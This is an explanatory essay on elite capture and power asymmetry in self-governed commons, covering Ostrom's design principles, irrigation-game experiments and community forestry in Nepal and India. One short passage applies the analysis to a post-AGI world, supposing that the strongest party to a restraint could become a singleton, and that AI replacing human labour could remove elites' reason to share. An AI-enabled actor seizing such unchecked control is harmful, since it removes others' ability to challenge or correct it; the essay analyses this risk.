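# Elite capture and unequal power in the polycentric governance of commons

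## Self-governed commons and the charge that elites capture them

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that is hard to keep people from using and where what one user takes leaves less for the others. In a lake full of fish, for example, anyone with a boat can reach the water, a fence would cost more than the catch is worth, and each fish one family catches is no longer available to the others. Groundwater, irrigation canals, pastures and forests have the same two properties. A commons can belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody.

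For decades many economists and officials expected users to ruin such resources. The best-known statement of this view is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain while everyone shares the damage from the extra grazing. If ten people share the pasture, he bears about a tenth of the damage, so he can gain from adding an animal even when the group loses overall. The other nine have the same incentive. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded, and many readers took this to mean that a government had to step in. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he limited the prediction to an "unmanaged commons". This is a large qualification because it leaves open whether the users could manage the commons themselves.

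### Users who make their own rules

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career on that question. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), describes how her team screened more than 500 case studies for the few with comparable detail on users, rules and the state of the resource. They selected 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran, 18 performed well, a higher share than among the 12 that government agencies ran. Thirty-three of the fishing groups governed themselves through informal rules about who could fish where and how, while the other 11 had no organisation at all.

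Laboratory experiments supported the same conclusion. Eight people each received tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared pool, whose return depended on what everyone put in. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put a total of 64 tokens into the pool, although they would earn considerably more at 36. Players who could not talk to each other put in even more than 64. Talking face to face raised joint earnings a good deal, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return after paying those fines. However, all eight players in this design faced the same payoff formula, so the results provide little evidence of what a richer or better-placed player would do with a chance to set the fines.

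Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that went with success. She gave up, because the case studies contained 27 different rules on who may use a resource and 112 on how, when and where users may harvest. What the long-lived systems had in common was more general, and she called these regularities design principles. Her lecture gives eight, in a wording that draws on a later review:

1. Boundaries: people know who the legitimate users are and where the resource ends.
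2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and users bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect may take part in making and changing them. (Power: who may change the rules.)
4. Monitoring: the people who watch the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to users. (Power: to whom monitors answer.)
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
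6. Conflict resolution: users have quick, cheap, local places to settle disputes with each other or with officials.
7. Recognition: the government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. (Power: whether the state backs or overrides them.)
8. Nesting: where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers.

The review covered more than 100 studies that had tested the principles, and two-thirds of those studies supported them. The principles are still a description of systems that lasted. The third requires that most affected people be allowed to take part, which leaves open who is excluded and whether everyone with a right to speak dares to use it. State recognition can protect a village's rules from meddling officials, but it can also protect whoever in the village wrote those rules.

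### Many centres of authority

The eighth principle connects the study of commons to an older argument about cities. Mid-century reformers complained that American metropolitan areas were a "crazy-quilt" of overlapping governments and wanted a single dominant centre instead. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who called that ideal "Gargantua", asked whether the patchwork might work. They described it as polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They wrote that it had to be determined case by case whether the centres actually acted independently. The centres would form a system to the extent that they took each other into account as competitors, made contracts and joint undertakings, or turned to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts.

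This definition allows for a central court or a national government, so long as that body does not command everything. It also assumes only that the centres are formally independent, and whether they are independent in practice has to be checked. A powerful body could therefore dominate its neighbours even if the organisation chart shows many equal centres.

The early work dealt with governments. A decade later, Vincent Ostrom explained in *Polycentricity* that the three had used "political" as a synonym for "government". Elinor Ostrom extended the idea to water users, fishers, forest villages and private associations, and by the time of her Nobel lecture the term "polycentric" covered arrangements at every scale. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, notes that researchers often study it in climate policy and in river basins and marine ecosystems, where one natural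 system contains many decision centres. In current use, polycentric governance means governance by several centres of authority that make rules partly independently and adjust to one another, with no single centre in command. Purely local self-government is narrower. An essay from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics treats it as only one form of system without central direction, with significant disadvantages as well as advantages.

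Supporters of polycentric governance claim it has three advantages. Local bodies can fit rules to local conditions, which a distant ministry knows poorly. Several bodies can try different rules at once and copy what works elsewhere. And when one body fails, others with overlapping duties can keep the system going. The first advantage has the most evidence. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam found that irrigation systems run by farmers were in better repair, produced more crops and delivered more water to the far end of the canal than government systems. A larger database of 229 systems later confirmed their better performance. Ostrom's studies of American policing in the 1970s found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. Scholars have asserted the other two advantages more often than they have measured them.

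According to the work on cities, polycentric systems also check bad government because dissatisfied citizens can move to another jurisdiction. This check is most useful to people who can afford to move. It is less useful to a farmer whose only field lies at the end of a canal, because the farmer cannot move the field.

### What the critics claim

Critical institutionalism and political ecology both start from power asymmetry, a lasting difference in how far actors can shape the goals, rules and outcomes of an arrangement. Critical institutionalism studies how institutions for shared resources grow out of everyday social life, history and power relations. Political ecology studies how political and economic power shapes access to nature and who bears the burdens of its use. Their objection to self-governed commons is often stated as a single complaint, that self-government means government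 by the local elite, but it contains four claims that each need a different kind of evidence.

One charge is that elites take more of the benefits. Political ecologists, along with economists who study aid projects, argue that a community with very unequal land and wealth will also divide water, timber or project money unequally. Poorer members also bear more of the burdens. A ban on cutting wood hurts a family that cooks with it, while a trader with capital can move into another business. To test this claim, a researcher needs data on what each group received and gave up, compared with its share of the population or of the work.

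Critical institutionalists are the main source of a further claim, that elites write the rules. In *Furthering critical institutionalism*, Cleaver and de Koning (2015) warn that old elites or new actors may capture newly created institutions. One mechanism they see is bricolage, in which people piece institutions together from existing customs and relationships. A new water committee that draws its authority from the village's social order is likely to reproduce its hierarchy. Inequality can persist even when the written rules are fair. At a village waterpoint in Zimbabwe, women related to the dominant family could negotiate flexibility in the rules, while a poor woman quickly paid fees she could not afford in order to keep her access and her reputation. In guidance on community projects, the World Bank also lists elites' freedom to write rules that discourage participation among the conditions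 that make harmful elite involvement likely.

Critical institutionalists also argue that weaker users stay out of the decisions or stay silent in them. Attending meetings takes time, and poor people often depend on fewer institutions for their living, so they risk more by quarrelling with one. In Peru, men regarded the official irrigation bodies as theirs, and some women who claimed a place in them suffered damage to their reputations. In *Capturing Critical Institutionalism*, Hall, Cleaver and colleagues (2014) also criticize mainstream research for habitually treating communities as homogeneous. A researcher who does this will read a meeting without objections as agreement, although the people with objections may have stayed away, or nobody may have been willing to put their problem on the agenda. The claim that weaker users are absent or silent is the hardest to test, because the evidence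 for it is partly what people did not do or say.

The remaining claim is that measuring only the health of a resource can miss everything described above. This criticism applies to some of the research in Ostrom's tradition, but not all of it. One study in her lecture compared 163 forests by asking a forester or ecologist to rate the density of each on a five-point scale. It found no statistical difference between official protected areas and other forests. That is useful to know about the trees, but density ratings can't show whether a landless family lost its firewood. Lam's work in Nepal does capture distribution, because the water reaching the far end of a canal depends on how much farmers upstream let past as well as on the engineering.

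Long survival, which Ostrom used to derive her principles, is a weaker guide to fairness. Cleaver and de Koning describe a water users' association in the Peruvian Andes that did not carry out its water management tasks but remained durable and influential because it served other local purposes. An institution can evidently last for reasons unrelated to its stated purpose, and one possible reason is that it suits elites.

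The two schools overlap but differ in emphasis. Political ecologists contribute most to the claim about benefits and costs, and they look beyond the village to states and markets. Critical institutionalists contribute most to the claims about rules and silence. Both object to judging success by the resource alone. Cleaver and de Koning draw on political ecology themselves, and they admit that some of the scholars they group under critical institutionalism would not use the label. They also acknowledge a debt to Ostrom, who called in her lecture for outcomes that are equitable as well as sustainable. The disagreement is over how far anyone can design institutions that produce such outcomes when the users are unequal. Even if the critics are right on all four counts, a central authority would not necessarily do better, since elites can capture ministries too.

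### Running things and profiting from them

Elite capture occurs when people who already have more wealth, status or office take a disproportionate share of the benefits of a shared programme or resource, or of control over its rules. Elite control means that better-off or better-connected people hold the posts and make the decisions. Control gives them an opportunity for capture, and observers easily mistake one for the other. Musgrave and Wong (2016), in *Towards a More Nuanced Theory of Elite Capture in Development Projects*, complain that few authors distinguish the two. They also divide elites into social, economic and political kinds. A retired police officer with a good reputation, a landowner who employs half the village and a chief have different sources of power, and probably different temptations.

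Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard found evidence from an anti-poverty project in Indonesia that elites can control a project without capturing its benefits. Benefits still reached the poor in the places where elites were in control, and less went to the poor where power was most evenly spread. Fritzen (2006) sets out to test this further in *Can the Design of Community-Driven Development Reduce the Risk of Elite Capture?* He points out that the researchers studied seven localities chosen for their strong capacity for collective action, so their work shows that benevolent control is possible but not how common it is.

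The two can also occur in one person. Lucas (2016), in *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra*, describes a village head who worked with a conservation group to map and protect the forests around the village's springs, but also took a 5 percent cut from a government-funded project. In the second village, the head ran every project himself, took 20 percent, and let officials receive cattle and housing first. A count of committee seats would have shown elite control in both villages, but not the difference that mattered to the other villagers.

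The same distinction matters for what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. One proposal is a long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what it values. This would depend on a restraint, an agreed limit on what actors may take, build or do. The parties to it might differ in power far more than farmers on one canal do. The strongest party might run the restraint for everyone's benefit, or it might use its position to become a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent challenges to its rule.

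## Irrigation canals where upstream farmers need downstream labour

On an irrigation canal, farmers near the source, known as head-enders, can take water before it reaches anyone else. Tail-enders, at the far end, get what the others leave. Land near the head is worth more where land markets work well, so head-enders are often wealthier, but they get water first even when they are poorer than the tail-enders.

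Head-enders still cannot do as they like, because a canal needs constant work. Silt fills the channels, banks leak and floods damage the intake, and a few families at the top may be unable to do all the repairs. Tail-enders who receive no water have no reason to help. Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, describe these incentives as interdependent and suggest that they may lead to cooperation under favourable conditions. On such a canal the strong depend heavily on the weak, meaning that they need weaker actors' labour, consent or property.

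Ostrom and Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, analysed the relationship as a bargain over upkeep that can benefit all sides. Each side compares an agreement with its fallback, which is what it would get if the agreement failed. If the downstream farmers stop working, the upstream farmers have to maintain the canal with fewer hands and may lose much of their own water. If the upstream farmers take all the water, the downstream farmers have only rain and whatever else they can do with their time. Usually, many divisions would leave both sides better off than their fallbacks, and they need not settle on the equal one. The side that would lose less from a breakdown can hold out for more.

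Ostrom and Gardner drew their evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note in *Unequal Irrigators* that one of these systems, where the richer farmers were at the tail, was better maintained than systems with poorer tail-enders. That fits the bargaining argument, since rich tail-enders are harder to ignore. It also fits the simpler explanation that rich farmers at the tail need the whole canal above them to work and can afford to pay for its upkeep.

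### Five players on one canal

Karl Wittfogel argued in 1957 that larger irrigation systems could not function without central control. Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2012), in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, built a game to find out when unequal users manage without it. They ran it with 32 groups of five people in Colombia and Thailand. Twenty-four groups came from villages that relied mainly on fishing, forestry or irrigated farming, and eight were made up of university students. Villagers typically earned one or two days' wages for playing.

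Players were randomly assigned positions along the imaginary canal, from player A at the head to player E at the tail. Player A's only advantage was therefore location, whereas a real farmer at the head of a canal might also have land or family connections.

In each round every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to invest in the canal. The total determined how much water there was. A total of 10 tokens or fewer produced no water at all. From 11 to 15 tokens produced 5 units, 16 to 20 produced 20, 21 to 25 produced 40, and 26 to 30 produced 60. After that the gains shrank, up to a maximum of 100 units for 46 tokens or more. Player A then took as much water as he or she wanted, followed by B, and so on down the canal. A token that a player kept was worth the same as a unit of water, so a player's earnings for the round were

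10 − tokens invested + units of water taken.

If all five players are selfish and expect the others to be selfish too, nobody invests. In the last round player A will take all the water, so the downstream players have no reason to invest. Player A can't produce water alone, because A's 10 tokens fall short of the minimum. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Each player keeps 10 tokens, and the group earns 50. The most a group can earn is 104, which it can reach by investing 41 tokens, sharing 95 units of water and keeping the remaining 9 tokens.

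Over the first ten rounds, real groups achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain from cooperating. The average player earned 14.40 a round, or 72 for the group.

Suppose that each player invests 5 tokens, and the 25 tokens yield 40 units of water. If the water is shared equally, each player gets 8 units and finishes with 13. If player A instead takes 20 units and leaves 5 for each of the others, player A finishes with 25 and the other four finish with 10, which is what they would have had if nobody had invested. If player A took any more, at least one downstream player would lose by contributing.

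Player A would earn 45 by taking all 40 units in the first round. If the others then refused to invest, player A would earn 10 in each later round, for a total of 135 over ten rounds. Leaving the others their 5 units each in every round would earn player A 250, provided the others kept contributing.

Player A is in the position of what the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit. A roving bandit robs people of everything and moves on, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A stationary bandit settles down and takes a regular share, like a tax, but leaves his victims enough to make it worthwhile to keep producing. Both sides do better than under roving bandits, but the stationary bandit looks for the rate that brings him the most, which may be far from fair. An elite's dependence on the people it takes from therefore limits how much it can capture, but still allows it to capture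 a lot.

Janssen and colleagues found that players at the head took far more water than those at the tail, and that downstream players responded. When player A had taken 20 percent of the water or less, the group invested an average of 22.55 tokens in the next round. When player A had taken half or more, the average was 17.71. The researchers interpreted the difference as retaliation. Because the water schedule rises in steps, a drop of this size can halve the supply. A group that invests 22 tokens gets 40 units, while one that invests 18 gets 20. Player A also takes half the water in the worked round above, so people seem to have pulled back at about the point where contributing no longer left them better off, or somewhat before it.

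This comparison is weak because a group with a restrained player A may simply have been cooperative all along. The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for the group's previous investment and other characteristics. In that regression, groups tended to invest less in the round after an unequal division of water, but the effect for the first ten rounds alone was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The evidence is much stronger for the later rounds, when groups had adopted rules meant to make sharing more equal.

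Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) compared laboratory and field versions of the irrigation problem in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*. In both, head-enders took unequal shares, and downstream players revolted if those shares became very large. Janssen and colleagues concluded that a group can succeed only if its head-enders restrain themselves.

Some tail-enders tolerated a lot before they revolted. In the 2012 experiments, player E invested more, on average, than he or she got back in water. Villagers in that position left 27 percent of the water that reached them, whereas students took all of it. Some villagers explained that there are always people further downstream, or that trees and birds might need the last drops. They may have been trying to please the researchers, but they gave up real money. A head-ender can take more water when tail-enders behave this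 way than when they act only in their own interest. Players who trusted their community more also invested more in the first round, but upstream players with high trust took larger shares of the water, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to retaliate.

### Voting for a fairer order

After ten rounds, each group voted on which of three rules to use for the next ten. The first was to draw the order of taking water at random in every round. The second was to rotate the order so that each player came first twice. Under the third, each player had a quota of 20 percent, and an inspector came if a die showed a six. Anyone then found to have taken too much had to give back the excess and pay 6 more units. Twenty-two groups chose rotation, seven chose the quota and three chose the random order.

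Average earnings then fell from 14.40 to 13.32 per player per round, mainly because of rotation. Players knew when their turn at the head would come, so they invested more in those rounds and took most of the water. They invested little in the rounds when they stood further down. Players in the random-order groups invested before they knew their place, so they could not plan this way. Those groups kept up their investment, but there were only three of them.

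The quota's fine was too weak to deter a purely selfish player. Someone who took 12 units too many would lose 18 if the inspector came, but the inspector came only one time in six, so the expected loss was 3. But the quota set a clear standard, and downstream players reacted strongly when player A ignored it. Groups invested an average of 26.9 tokens after player A had kept to 20 percent, and 14.8 in the few cases where player A had taken half or more. At those levels of investment, the first group would have about 60 units of water and the second about 5.

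The groups earned less in total under the new rules, but their income was more equally divided, and the people who had started at positions D and E earned more than before.

The game is weak evidence against rotation on real canals, because its players could not talk to each other, and talking had made a large difference in Ostrom's laboratory experiments. The rule in the game also changed only who went first, and the first player could still take everything. Farmers who rotate water usually give each person a fixed time slot, which limits what one person can take. In *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, Tang and Ostrom report that 22 of the 37 systems for which they give the procedure distribute water by fixed time slots alone. Such a schedule needs little supervision, because each farmer has a strong reason to arrive when his or her own slot begins. It works badly when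 the flow is erratic, since a farmer may arrive on time and find the channel empty.

The vote was also more equal than many village decisions. Each player, including player A, had one vote, and three votes were enough to pass a rule. The result might have been different if the upstream farmer had also lent money to his neighbours or chaired the water committee.

### When the canal needs fewer hands

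Everything so far depends on player A needing the others' labour. If a machine did the 25 tokens' worth of work in the worked round at no cost, there would still be 40 units of water. Player A could take all of them and finish with 50, while the other four would keep their 10 tokens and get nothing from the canal. They would have no labour to withhold in response. Sharing the water equally would leave each player with 18, so the machine could make everybody better off, but player A would no longer have a reason to share. Powerful actors might lose that reason too if AI did the work they now need from others.

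In this example, the four downstream players end up no worse off than under a stationary bandit who had already taken as much as they would bear. They lose most if they previously had a good bargain. Their 10 tokens also represent work they can do elsewhere for the same reward, and a machine that took over that work too would lower their fallback.

Headworks, the structures that divert water from a river into a canal, offer a partial test in real canals. Farmers who use a simple dam of stones and branches need many people to rebuild it after floods, while a permanent concrete structure needs less of that labour. Lam's analysis of Nepal covered 127 irrigation systems and nearly 25 more that he surveyed himself. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that systems with modern headworks did worse on all of his measures of performance, including water delivery and the number of crops that farmers could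 grow at the tail end, although engineers would expect such headworks to improve the whole system. Lam took the poorer performance as confirmation that modern headworks strengthen the bargaining position of head-enders.

His explanation is plausible and predicts the poor results at the tail, but the correlation alone does not prove it. Governments and donors may have built modern headworks mainly on systems that were already in trouble, and his sample was not random, although it represented the regions of Nepal.

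How farmers divide maintenance work also seems to depend on how much of it a canal requires. Of Tang and Ostrom's 47 case studies, 11 recorded both the labour for maintenance and the rule for sharing it. In seven, every farmer owed the same amount of work, and the average was 2.3 days per person a year. In the other four, farmers who received more water or cultivated more land had to work more, and the average was 17.7 days. Tang and Ostrom infer that canals which need a lot of maintenance tend to adopt the proportional rule. One would expect this if tail-enders can refuse to work, because two days of unpaid work are easy to tolerate but hardly anyone would give up more than two weeks a year for very little water. Eleven cases are few, though, and the causation could run the other way if fairer rules make people willing to do more.

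Outside help can also damage cooperation without replacing any labour. In the Indian village of Tanrwan, farmers already repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled the upper reaches to stop illegal diversions. In 1978 a government agency set up an official farmers' society. It required the farmers to line 3.1 kilometres of channel with bricks and to adopt a rotation that did not suit their soil and terrain. Officials failed to release water on schedule, and illegal diversions upstream made the supply unreliable. The farmers wanted to let the earth settle before laying the bricks, which the agency took for a lack of cooperation. Tang and Ostrom, who retell the case from Nirmal Sengupta's research, write that unresolved conflicts left the farmers cooperating less than before the society existed.

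In Nepal's Indrawati River basin, an intervention in 19 small farmer-managed systems was intended as an experiment in involving farmers from the beginning, in planning, designing and building the works. Ratajczyk (2018), who studied data on these systems from three decades, cautions that researchers still do not understand well how such attempts at control affect performance over time.

Where a bureaucracy allocates the water, farmers at the head of a canal can seek help from officials instead of their neighbours. In *Governing the Commons?*, Jacoby and Mansuri used data on the land and political influence of nearly a quarter of a million irrigators in Pakistan's Indus basin to estimate farmers' lobbying power along each canal. Water supply and land values fell from head to tail, and they fell more steeply on canals where farmers at the head had more lobbying power than those at the tail.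 So the advantage of being upstream persists under state management, and political influence can add to it.

Upstream and downstream farmers also depend less on each other when they can earn a living elsewhere. In Tamil Nadu, India, Pranab Bardhan found worse maintenance, more rule-breaking and more conflict over water in villages with better links to towns. He also found weak evidence that farmers with another source of irrigation broke the water rules more often. The effect on bargaining depends on who has the alternative. A downstream farmer with a job in town can more easily refuse to dig, while a landowner with a private well hardly needs downstream farmers to dig. The Tamil Nadu data measure how well connected each village was, but not which farmers could use the connection.

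### Could inequality help?

Olson gave a reason to welcome inequality. A person who receives a large enough share of the benefit from a shared good will provide it even if nobody else helps. If one landowner owns half the irrigated land, he gets half the benefit of a clean canal, which may be worth the whole cost of cleaning it. The smaller farmers then get a clean canal without contributing. Economists call this the Olson effect.

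This effect could plausibly operate on some canals. In the village of Pul Eliya, in what was then Ceylon, each landowner had to clean the stretch of canal that ran through his own land, so large owners had more to do and more to gain. The effect should also be stronger where a project needs a large outlay before it yields anything. A dam, for example, waters no fields until it is finished, and a wealthy family may be the only one able to pay for it. Historical work on India, China and Japan describes local elites who helped set up irrigation in this way, partly because they also controlled the decisions.

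The experimental game has such a threshold, and it also shows that Olson's argument addresses whether somebody maintains the canal but not who gets the water. If player A had 41 extra tokens and invested them all, A could produce 95 units of water and gain 54, the same total gain that five perfectly cooperative players could achieve. The canal would be in excellent condition, but A could take all the water. Small users benefit from a rich user's effort only if the good reaches them, and on a canal the head-ender can prevent that.

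Later theorists combined Olson's idea with the reasons why inequality might do harm. In one model by Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, people whose wealth falls below a certain level do not conserve a resource, whatever others do, because they have too little to gain from it. As inequality grows from an equal start, more people fall below that level and conservation breaks down. At extreme inequality, one user has so much at stake that he conserves alone. The relationship between inequality and conservation is therefore U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle. The model has no formal rules, and each additional unit of effort brings in the same additional harvest until the resource runs out. Models with other assumptions can give different answers, so the question has to be settled by evidence.

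Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson reviewed the surveys that were large enough for statistical comparison. The table gives their main results on inequality.

| Where, and who did the research | Size | What went with greater inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal (Lam) | 127 irrigation systems and nearly 25 more | Unequal incomes: worse water delivery and lower productivity, but no clear difference in physical condition |
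| Tamil Nadu, India (Bardhan) | 48 irrigation units | Unequal landholdings: worse canal maintenance; conflict was most likely at middling inequality |
| Guanajuato, Mexico (Dayton-Johnson) | 54 systems | Unequal landholdings: worse maintenance overall, through the choice of water rules |
| Northern Pakistan (Khwaja) | 123 projects, including roads | Unequal landholdings or project returns: maintenance was worst at middling inequality |
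| Philippines (Fujita and colleagues) | 46 systems | More water at the head than at the tail: worse overall performance |
| 15 countries (Tang) | 47 case studies | Unequal incomes: less obedience to rules and worse maintenance |

Tang's figures show the largest contrast. He could judge income differences in 27 of his cases. Where they were low, 89 percent of the systems had both good maintenance and farmers who followed the rules, compared with 75 percent where they were moderate and 17 percent where they were high. He warned against reading too much into this because many of the case studies lacked information on income differences.

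Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson conclude that inequality on canals usually does harm or has no measurable effect, and that the Olson effect does not predominate. The U-shape has some support, especially in Pakistan, where maintenance improved again at high levels of inequality, though that finding concerns only maintenance. The result on conflict in Tamil Nadu is harder to interpret. Villages with very unequal landholdings had little conflict over water, much like the most equal ones. Perhaps the large landowners kept order and everybody was reasonably content. Critical institutionalists would suspect that poor farmers had grievances they could not safely raise. The number of conflicts does not show which explanation is right.

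These surveys may miss the worst effects of inequality, because farmers who fail to organise have no community-run system for a researcher to visit. The results may also not hold at other scales. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggest that a disproportionately powerful actor might make cooperation more likely in international climate agreements.

Their review also includes evidence on the claim that elites write the rules. In Mexico, villages with more unequal landholdings were more likely to allocate water in proportion to land, which suits large owners, and canals under that rule were in poorer repair. In Tamil Nadu, greater inequality was associated with a different rule, under which large owners also paid more of the maintenance costs, and this rule was associated with better cooperation. Unequal villages can therefore adopt rules that favour the rich or rules that require more from them.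 Tamil Nadu's village elites broke the water rules less often when they had written them, as one would expect, since people who write rules can make them convenient to follow. Compliance was highest where farmers believed that the village had made the rules jointly.

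## Timber and committee seats in the community forests of Nepal and India

Poor villagers have less bargaining power over a forest than over a canal. Farmers at the head of Nepal's canals need other people to help clear the silt, but a degraded forest often grows back if people and animals stay out, so the better-off mainly need the poor to stop cutting. Poor families give up firewood and fodder when they stop, and what they get in return depends on who writes the rules for sharing the forest's products.

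India and Nepal both let village groups manage part of their state-owned forest. India launched its Joint Forest Management programme in 1990, and Nepal began a similar one in 1993. By the early 2000s the groups involved about 8.4 million households in India and 1 million in Nepal. The government still owns the land and can restrict felling. Each group usually has a general body drawn from the whole village, which meets once or twice a year, and an executive committee of 9 to 15 people, which meets about once a month. The committee has the most say over when the forest opens, what people may take and what happens to rule-breakers.

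### Cheap timber, paid for in advance

Some community forests in Nepal's southern lowlands contain valuable timber, so elites have more to capture there. *High value forests, hidden economies and elite capture* (Iversen, Chhetry and colleagues, 2006) examines one user group in the area, which sold timber to its members at 300 Nepalese rupees (Rs) a cubic foot when the local price was up to Rs 600. A member who bought the full quota of 50 cubic feet paid Rs 15,000 for timber worth up to Rs 30,000, gaining up to Rs 15,000. A woman doing farm work at about Rs 70 a day would have needed 214 days to earn that much.

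Every member was offered the same discounted price, but buyers had to pay in advance, and this shut out the poor. A full quota cost Rs 15,000, or 214 days' pay for a woman on farm wages. Even five cubic feet, a tenth of the quota, would have cost her 21 days' pay. A neighbour with savings could buy timber worth twice what he paid.

A discount of this kind is a hidden subsidy, because the group gives money away without ever recording a payment. For the group as a whole it came to Rs 1,500,000. That is the result of a gap of Rs 300 on 5,000 cubic feet, or a hundred full quotas:

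5,000 × (600 − 300) = 1,500,000.

The whole harvest was worth a little over Rs 3 million. Costs took somewhat under Rs 1 million of this and left a net benefit of Rs 2,325,000. The subsidy's share of the net benefit was therefore

1,500,000 ÷ 2,325,000 = 64.5 percent.

Only Rs 825,000 remained for all other purposes. The subsidy figure is closer to an upper limit than an average because Rs 600 was the top of the local price range. At Rs 500 a cubic foot, the subsidy would have been Rs 1 million, still more than half of the net benefit, which would also have been smaller.

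Some timber never entered the accounts. The group's books left out 857 cubic feet, and hidden sales came to Rs 436,000. That is about 14 percent of the total value of the harvest, or 19 percent of the net benefit. (Some percentages printed in the paper do not match its own rupee amounts; these follow the amounts.)

The subsidy was more than three times as large as the hidden timber sales, although an auditor would probably worry most about the missing timber. Nobody had to falsify anything to obtain the subsidy, so honest bookkeeping would have exposed the hidden sales without ending it.

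A low price is defensible because members help to protect the forest and need timber for their houses, and at Rs 600 even fewer poor families could have bought any. But only those who bought timber benefited from the low price. If the group had charged the full local price, up to Rs 1,500,000 more would have gone into its common fund, where members who never bought timber would have had some claim on it. The group could also have let poor members pay after selling part of their timber, but whether it adopts either change depends on who makes its decisions.

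The group had seven chairmen in under ten years, but this turnover evidently did not stop the capture. Members may have removed chairmen who misbehaved, or rivals may have been competing for a lucrative job. The number of chairmen alone is consistent with both explanations.

The condition of the forest still improved, so a rating of the trees alone would have missed the capture. The case shows in detail how capture through prices works, but because Iversen and colleagues chose it deliberately rather than at random, it does not indicate how many groups in the lowlands operate this way.

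### Members without a voice

The economist Bina Agarwal gave a name to the wider problem in *Participatory exclusions, community forestry, and gender* (2001). A participatory exclusion occurs when a group that villagers are supposed to run together shuts out some of them, usually the most disadvantaged. She distinguishes six levels of participation:

1. Nominal: being a member.
2. Passive: hearing about decisions afterwards, or attending meetings without speaking.
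3. Consultative: giving an opinion when someone asks for it, with no guarantee that it will count.
4. Activity-specific: taking on particular tasks.
5. Active: expressing opinions, whether or not anyone asks, or taking other initiatives.
6. Interactive: having influence over decisions, and holding office.

Many women were not even members of their forest group's general body. Agarwal (2001), in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour*, reports that of 22 Indian states, eight admitted only one person per household, in practice the male head, and only three admitted every adult. Membership in Nepal was also by household, and women made up 3.5 percent of the recorded users in seven groups in the east of the country. Women who were not members learned little about what went on. Some in the Indian state of Orissa told Agarwal that when they asked their husbands about a meeting, the men replied that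 their wives would gain nothing by knowing.

Women who did join faced other obstacles. In many villages, custom has women sit on the floor or at the back while older men sit on cots, and a woman does not contradict a senior male relative in public. Meetings can also last for hours when women have meals to cook and cattle to feed. Critical institutionalists would recognise this pattern, in which members bring the village's existing customs into the new committees.

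Excluding the women made it harder for them to get firewood. Agarwal visited 87 forest sites in 1998 and 1999. Firewood was available at 80 of them, but at 45 of the 80 the group had banned its collection. Twenty-one of these never opened the forest, and the other 24 opened it for a few days a year. Women and girls gather nearly all the firewood, so they had to walk further, burn dung or leaves, or steal. At some protected sites in Gujarat and West Bengal, the time needed to collect one headload had risen from one or two hours to four or five. In the Gujarat village of Pingot, which had won a conservation award, women said resentfully that the men no longer let them even look at the forest.

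Most groups gave equal amounts of cut wood or grass to every member who had contributed to protection, such as by patrolling or helping to pay a guard. Hours of extra walking did not count. Labourers who were away all day could not easily patrol or pay, and non-members usually received nothing. An equal bundle also mattered more to a landless family with no trees or crop waste than to a family that had its own. A few groups auctioned their grass, which, like requiring advance payment for timber, favours people with cash.

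Agarwal concludes that in many places women's shortages of wood had more to do with their weak bargaining position than with the total supply. By one estimate, which she allows may be too high, some villages in Gujarat had many times the forest they needed to supply their own fuel and some other basic needs. Other researchers blame governments that limit the use of forests for environmental reasons, which would leave the poor short of wood no matter who ran the committee. Both explanations can be true, since official limits can reduce the amount taken from a forest while the committee influences who gets it.

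### Rich households on the committee

Yadav, Bigsby and MacDonald (2008), in *Who are Controlling Community Forestry User Groups in Nepal?*, surveyed 310 households in 31 groups in Baglung, a district in Nepal's middle hills. Rich households made up about 18 percent of the sample but held 52 percent of the committee seats. The poorest households held less than 4 percent of the seats, although they made up 14 or 18 percent of the sample (the paper gives both figures). The castes that the researchers class as elite were 41 percent of the district's population and held 76 percent of the seats. Dalits, at the bottom of the caste order, were 13 percent of the population and held 8 percent of the seats.

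Yadav and colleagues also found that households that rented out irrigated land were more likely to hold a committee seat. A tenant who wants a longer firewood season may therefore have to argue against his own landlord, which could discourage him from speaking up. Belonging to a non-governmental organisation (NGO) was associated with roughly double the odds of sitting on the committee. The researchers suggest that NGOs teach people to lead and could do the same for the poor, though confident people may simply be more likely to join both NGOs and committees. None of these links is very secure, because the analysis began with 44 possible explanations and dropped the weakest one at a time, which tends to leave some coincidences looking like findings. The seat counts do not depend on this procedure.

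In the same 31 groups, poor and low-caste households received more forest products and had longer periods to collect them where they held more of the committee seats. This is some of the most direct evidence that control of the rules affects who benefits, but it is still a correlation. A village already inclined to share might both choose poor committee members and treat poor households well.

### What changes as women gain seats

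Agarwal (2010), in *Does Women’s Proportional Strength Affect their Participation?*, measured how women's participation changes with their share of committee seats. Her 2000–01 survey covered 135 forest groups in Gujarat and Nepal. For this analysis she used the committees with both men and women, 57 in Gujarat and 38 in Nepal.

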